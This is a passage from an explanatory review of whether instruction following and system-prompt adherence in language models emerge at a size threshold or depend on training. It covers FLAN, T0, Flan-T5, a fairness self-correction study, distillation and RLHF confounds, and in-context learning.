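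They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that arises as the system grows, a rapid transition to a new organisation, compressed internal representations, new building blocks for encoding information, and skills that carry over to different tasks. They also set a higher standard of evidence for trained systems than for physical ones, because training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually and impressive behaviour may just be a direct result of that. Test scores alone can't establish emergence, so researchers have to look inside the network.

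By this standard, even a true discontinuity might not count as emergence. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a program that works only once someone adds the last missing piece, when performance leaps but the program has not acquired a new kind of organisation. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, but concludes that neural networks show genuine emergence.

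Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci turn the proposal into three tests: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether it screens off the details of the network. For "answer only in French", the mechanism might be an internal variable z that represents the required language. It should take the same value for different wordings of the request, but not when the system prompt merely mentions that the user once lived in France. Setting z to French without any system prompt should produce French answers. And once z is known, the wording of the system prompt s should no longer help to predict the response y to a question q:

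p(y | z, s, q) ≈ p(y | z, q)

This would be evidence for a mechanism that controls the language of the answer. The case for emergent instruction following would be stronger if the same mechanism also handled word limits, personas and forbidden topics, and if only larger models had it. Small models might instead rely on separate associations, such as the word "French" making French words more likely. Adherence could rise smoothly even as the shared mechanism replaced these associations.

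Existing evidence falls well short of this. Usama and Chang's classifier could identify the type of system prompt from a model's activations, but reading information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Krakauer and colleagues have similar doubts about one of the best-known candidates for emergence, a model trained on Othello moves that appeared to form an internal picture of the board. Other researchers have described that picture as a "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the model used it to choose legal moves was weak.

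## Is the threshold set by size or by training?

Reported thresholds for instruction following have fallen a long way since 2021. In Google's FLAN experiment the threshold was 68 billion parameters, and a month later another team found gains at 3 billion. For the fairness requests that Anthropic tested, it fell from 22 billion parameters to 3.8 billion. But the newer models differed from the older ones in training as well as size, so it is hard to say what lowered the threshold. None of these experiments used system prompts.

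### T0 and Flan-T5

The result at 3 billion parameters comes from Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and named them T0. Both started from Google's T5, which has an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the network reads the whole prompt and another writes the answer. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, uses a single network that reads and writes from left to right. T5's developers trained it mainly to fill in words they had removed from a text, and then, for a shorter period, to predict the next token.

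The tuning method was close to FLAN's. The team rewrote existing datasets as instructions, held four kinds of task out of training, and tested the models on those. The larger model did at least as well as GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, with one-sixteenth as many parameters. Tuning also helped the 3-billion-parameter model, whereas FLAN's tuning had lowered accuracy at 8 billion parameters. The scoring was thresholded because it counted only the permitted answer with the highest log-probability.

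Webson and colleagues suggest T5's pretraining and their more varied prompts as reasons for the difference. They collected prompts from 36 contributors, and one prompt casts the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. Their experiments give some support to the idea that prompt variety matters. When they increased the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7, the 11-billion-parameter model's median accuracy rose on 8 of the 11 datasets. The FLAN team, by contrast, had found that extra templates made almost no difference.

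A third possible reason is the difference in baselines. The untuned T5 received the same instructions as T0, whereas the untuned LaMDA-PT received text to complete. This made T0's baseline easier to beat, although it doesn't explain T0's results against GPT-3. Prompt format did affect T0's accuracy. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, removing the instruction raised it from about 34% to 58%.

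If scale is measured by training computation instead of parameters, the 3-billion-parameter result may not have lowered the threshold. Wei and colleagues list the 11-billion-parameter T5 at 3.3 × 10²² operations. If computation is proportional to size, the 3-billion-parameter version took about 9 × 10²¹, slightly more than the 7 × 10²¹ used to train the 8-billion-parameter model that FLAN's tuning made worse.

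Flan-T5 is a later Google family. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists it in five sizes: 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2024) tuned T5 and the much larger PaLM on about 1,800 tasks, compared with FLAN's 62 datasets. They report that tuning raised the scores of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.4% on average and greatly improved T5, and that Flan-T5 performs strongly even compared with an untuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

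*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating size from training. The team tuned all five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks, then measured accuracy on MMLU's exam questions, which were not in the tuning data. Accuracy kept improving as they added tasks in every model with at least 250 million parameters, and peaked earlier only in the smallest model. This counts against the FLAN team's explanation that about 40 tasks had used up the capacity of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. On tasks that were in the tuning data, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, but they fell less in larger models, so capacity still mattered there.

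They also kept the model fixed at 3 billion parameters and changed the tuning data. These are its MMLU scores without worked examples, where guessing would give 25%:

| Tuning data | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6% |
| FLAN's 2021 data | 41.4% |
| P3++, the pool that supplied T0's prompts | 46.1% |
| Flan 2022 | 50.3% |

If the threshold is 45% accuracy, 3 billion parameters are enough with two of these collections and too few with the other two. Tuning on FLAN's own data raised this T5's accuracy well above chance, so the data alone probably doesn't explain why tuning failed on the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT. With the best collection, this T5 slightly outscored OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model whose tuning tasks were about 94% the same. Longpre and colleagues think differences in how the two teams wrote and mixed their prompts may account for much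 of this result, but the models' pretraining and architecture differed too.

### A fairness threshold at 3.8 billion parameters

Guangliang Liu and colleagues repeated two of Anthropic's fairness tests on public models in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024). They tested seven models: GPT-2 with 355 million and 774 million parameters, OLMo with 1 billion, Phi-3 with 3.8 billion, and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion. They followed Anthropic's wording for the requests and put them in the user's turn.

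Each response was scored as either fair or not. On Winogender, the pronoun test, a response counted as fair if it began with "they", "their" or "them". On BBQ, the stereotype test, the team used only ambiguous questions and accepted only answers equivalent to "unknown". This avoids the floor effect in Anthropic's bias score.

Asking for an unbiased answer improved the scores of all models with at least 3.8 billion parameters. It didn't help the smaller ones, and it made the 1-billion-parameter model worse. The two GPT-2 models couldn't produce answers in the right format, so they scored about 0 with or without the request.

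On Winogender, Liu and colleagues also tried more specific requests, ending with an instruction to answer with "they". With that instruction, all the models with at least 3.8 billion parameters scored perfectly, but the smaller ones still did not. Anthropic had suggested that small models might lack either the ability to follow instructions or a concept of stereotyping. Answering with "they" doesn't require a concept of stereotyping, so these small models evidently had trouble following instructions.

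But that trouble may have had little to do with size. GPT-2 and the version of OLMo that the study links to had no instruction tuning, while the Phi-3 model did. The models on either side of the gap between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters therefore differed in training as well as size. An instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters might have passed.

Above that line, larger models didn't always do better. Phi-3 beat all three Llama 2 models on BBQ, with and without the request, although the largest of them has 18 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training, but Microsoft and Meta also used different pretraining data, and the study can't separate the two causes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no public family covers the whole range of sizes. Within Llama 2, where the comparison is cleaner, all three sizes improved, so if that family has a threshold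 for these requests, it is below 7 billion parameters.

The researchers also asked the models to give biased answers, which should make an obedient model less fair. Llama 2 became less fair on every test at 7 and 70 billion parameters. Phi-3 became less fair on questions about religion and physical appearance, but fairer on Winogender. Some of its improvement on Winogender may therefore be a trained reaction to any mention of bias. Researchers who only ask for fairness would count that reaction as steerability.

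### How training can create or hide a jump

Comparing models within one family doesn't fully separate size from training, because a developer may train the sizes differently. Developers often train a small model by distillation, in which it learns to imitate the answers or token probabilities of a large one. This can make the small model follow system prompts better than ordinary tuning data would. A developer might also spend more on RLHF for its largest models, which bring in more revenue.

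Suppose that four models with the same tuning have log-odds of adherence of −2, −1, 0 and 1, and that either kind of extra training adds 2. Converting these invented figures to percentages gives:

| Parameters | 1B | 3B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tuning for all | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Extra RLHF for the two largest | 12% | 27% | 88% | 95% |
| Distillation for the two smallest | 50% | 73% | 50% | 73% |

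Although size has the same effect in every row, the second row appears to show a jump between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the third shows no overall improvement with size. Distillation could also hide a real jump by improving the models below it. A continuous metric wouldn't reveal it, because the compliance margins themselves would have changed.

For system prompts, the content of the tuning data matters as well as the amount. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, reports that conversations with a system message are scarce in public data, so the developers had to create their own. They wrote matching system prompts for existing conversations that included details about the assistant's identity, such as its name. They also added generic system prompts to other conversations at random, because in early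 versions of the model the system prompt had influenced answers even when it was irrelevant. Finally, people translated the system prompts so that the model would follow them in several languages.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center reports that this worked well, but it judged the effect by reading responses and gives no adherence scores. A developer who skipped this step could release a large model that follows requests in the user's turn but largely ignores the system prompt. If the developer then added system prompts to the training data for a larger model, steerability would appear to outsiders to emerge with size. Mu and colleagues showed by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B that such data can matter even when model size is fixed.

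Salamandra's 2- and 7-billion-parameter chat models would suit a controlled comparison because both were tuned on the same data with the same settings. FLAN, T0 and Anthropic's study also tuned each size the same way. But a tuning recipe that works for a large model may work badly for a small one, so such comparisons show only the effect of size under one recipe. Finding the smallest model that can follow instructions would require the best recipe for each size.

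Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute for training models of different sizes the same way. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested personas in long conversations and found that playing a character made models worse at following ordinary instructions, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Their analysis adjusted for average differences between model families, but because it used the developers' finished models, it couldn't correct for a family whose larger model had been tuned better.

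### Does instruction tuning only reveal in-context learning?

Tuning might also reveal an ability that a model already has. A pretrained model can often continue a pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Three English questions with French answers may be enough to get a fourth answer in French, even from a model that would ignore the instruction "answer only in French". In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that apparent emergent abilities come from in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. On their account, instruction tuning lets a model draw on in-context learning without examples.

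*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises experiments on 22 tasks with models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the exceptions tests knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can memorise, and the other tests the grammar of nonsense words.

In a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), looked at instruction tuning more directly. They used FLAN's method to tune Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B on 37 tasks. They gave the tuned models instructions and the pretrained models worked examples. The two versions tended to do well on the same tasks. The tests included six BIG-Bench tasks that were not in the tuning data, and earlier work had labelled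 three of them emergent. The tuned models solved none of these six that the pretrained models couldn't solve from examples.

This correlation is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism, because two models with the same pretraining would probably find the same tasks hard even if they solved them in different ways. Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They trained models to write their own worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the pretrained model. They conclude from the results that tuning teaches a model to interpret instructions for new tasks. The experiment shows that a tuned model can turn an instruction into examples, but not that it does something equivalent internally when it answers directly.

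Longpre and colleagues found another link between examples and instructions. When they removed prompts with worked examples from the tuning data, the 3-billion-parameter T5's MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 47.3%, even though the test prompts contained no examples.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, perform so much better that the 2024 findings may no longer apply. Models have improved a great deal since then, too. But a high score from a model with extensive further training doesn't show whether that training created the ability or revealed it. Havlík's objection is more philosophical. He argues that worked examples, instructions and questions are all just patterns of activation inside a network, so there is no basis for crediting an ability to the examples instead of the model. He is right that examples achieve nothing without a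 network that can use them. But scores drop when researchers remove the examples and leave the network unchanged, which shows that the performance depended on the examples.

The more serious difficulty is that in-context learning itself depends on size. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that a pretrained model must be "sufficiently large" to generalise from examples, and many of the jumps in Wei and colleagues' survey occurred on tasks with examples in the prompt. If models follow system prompts through in-context learning, the threshold for following them may be the threshold for in-context learning, which would still need explaining.

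The theory that tuning only reveals in-context learning can be tested with system prompts. Researchers could show pretrained models of several sizes a few English questions with French answers, and give the tuned versions the system prompt "answer only in French". If the theory is right, the compliance margin should start to rise at about the same size in the pretrained and tuned models. If it starts to rise at much smaller sizes in the tuned models, tuning must be adding something.

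### A threshold that moves can still be sharp

When a small model fails to follow instructions, another way of training it may still succeed, and one success is enough to show that the size is sufficient. FLAN's 68 billion parameters and Anthropic's 22 billion were therefore never minimum requirements. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the scale at which an ability emerges is "not an immutable property of the ability". They pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used RLHF to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones. They also counted 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, did better than guessing, while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not.

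The threshold can shift even after training. With extra attention to the system prompt, the smaller of Xiang's two Qwen2.5 models answered in French more often than the unmodified larger one. But the extra attention also raised the share of the larger model's long outputs that drifted into talking about the instruction, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. In eight-turn conversations, it seemed to help the larger model stay in French, but with 32 conversations per condition, the difference could have been chance.

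All this defeats the claim that models need some fixed number of parameters to follow instructions. It doesn't show that adherence improves gradually. Let N be a model's size and N*(T) the threshold size under training recipe T. One simple possibility is

adherence = g(N / N*(T))

where g is a curve that may be steep or shallow. A better recipe lowers N*(T), which moves the curve to the left on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. Water behaves in a similar way: it boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on top of Mount Everest, but the change to vapour is abrupt in both places.

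The sharp transitions in Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies suggest that language models can have thresholds of this kind. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, when the biographies made up less than a critical share of the training text, the amount of text required to memorise them grew exponentially as that share shrank. The equivalent experiment for system prompts would tune models of closely spaced sizes from one family with two different recipes, then compare their compliance margins to see whether better training only shifts the curve or also makes it less steep.
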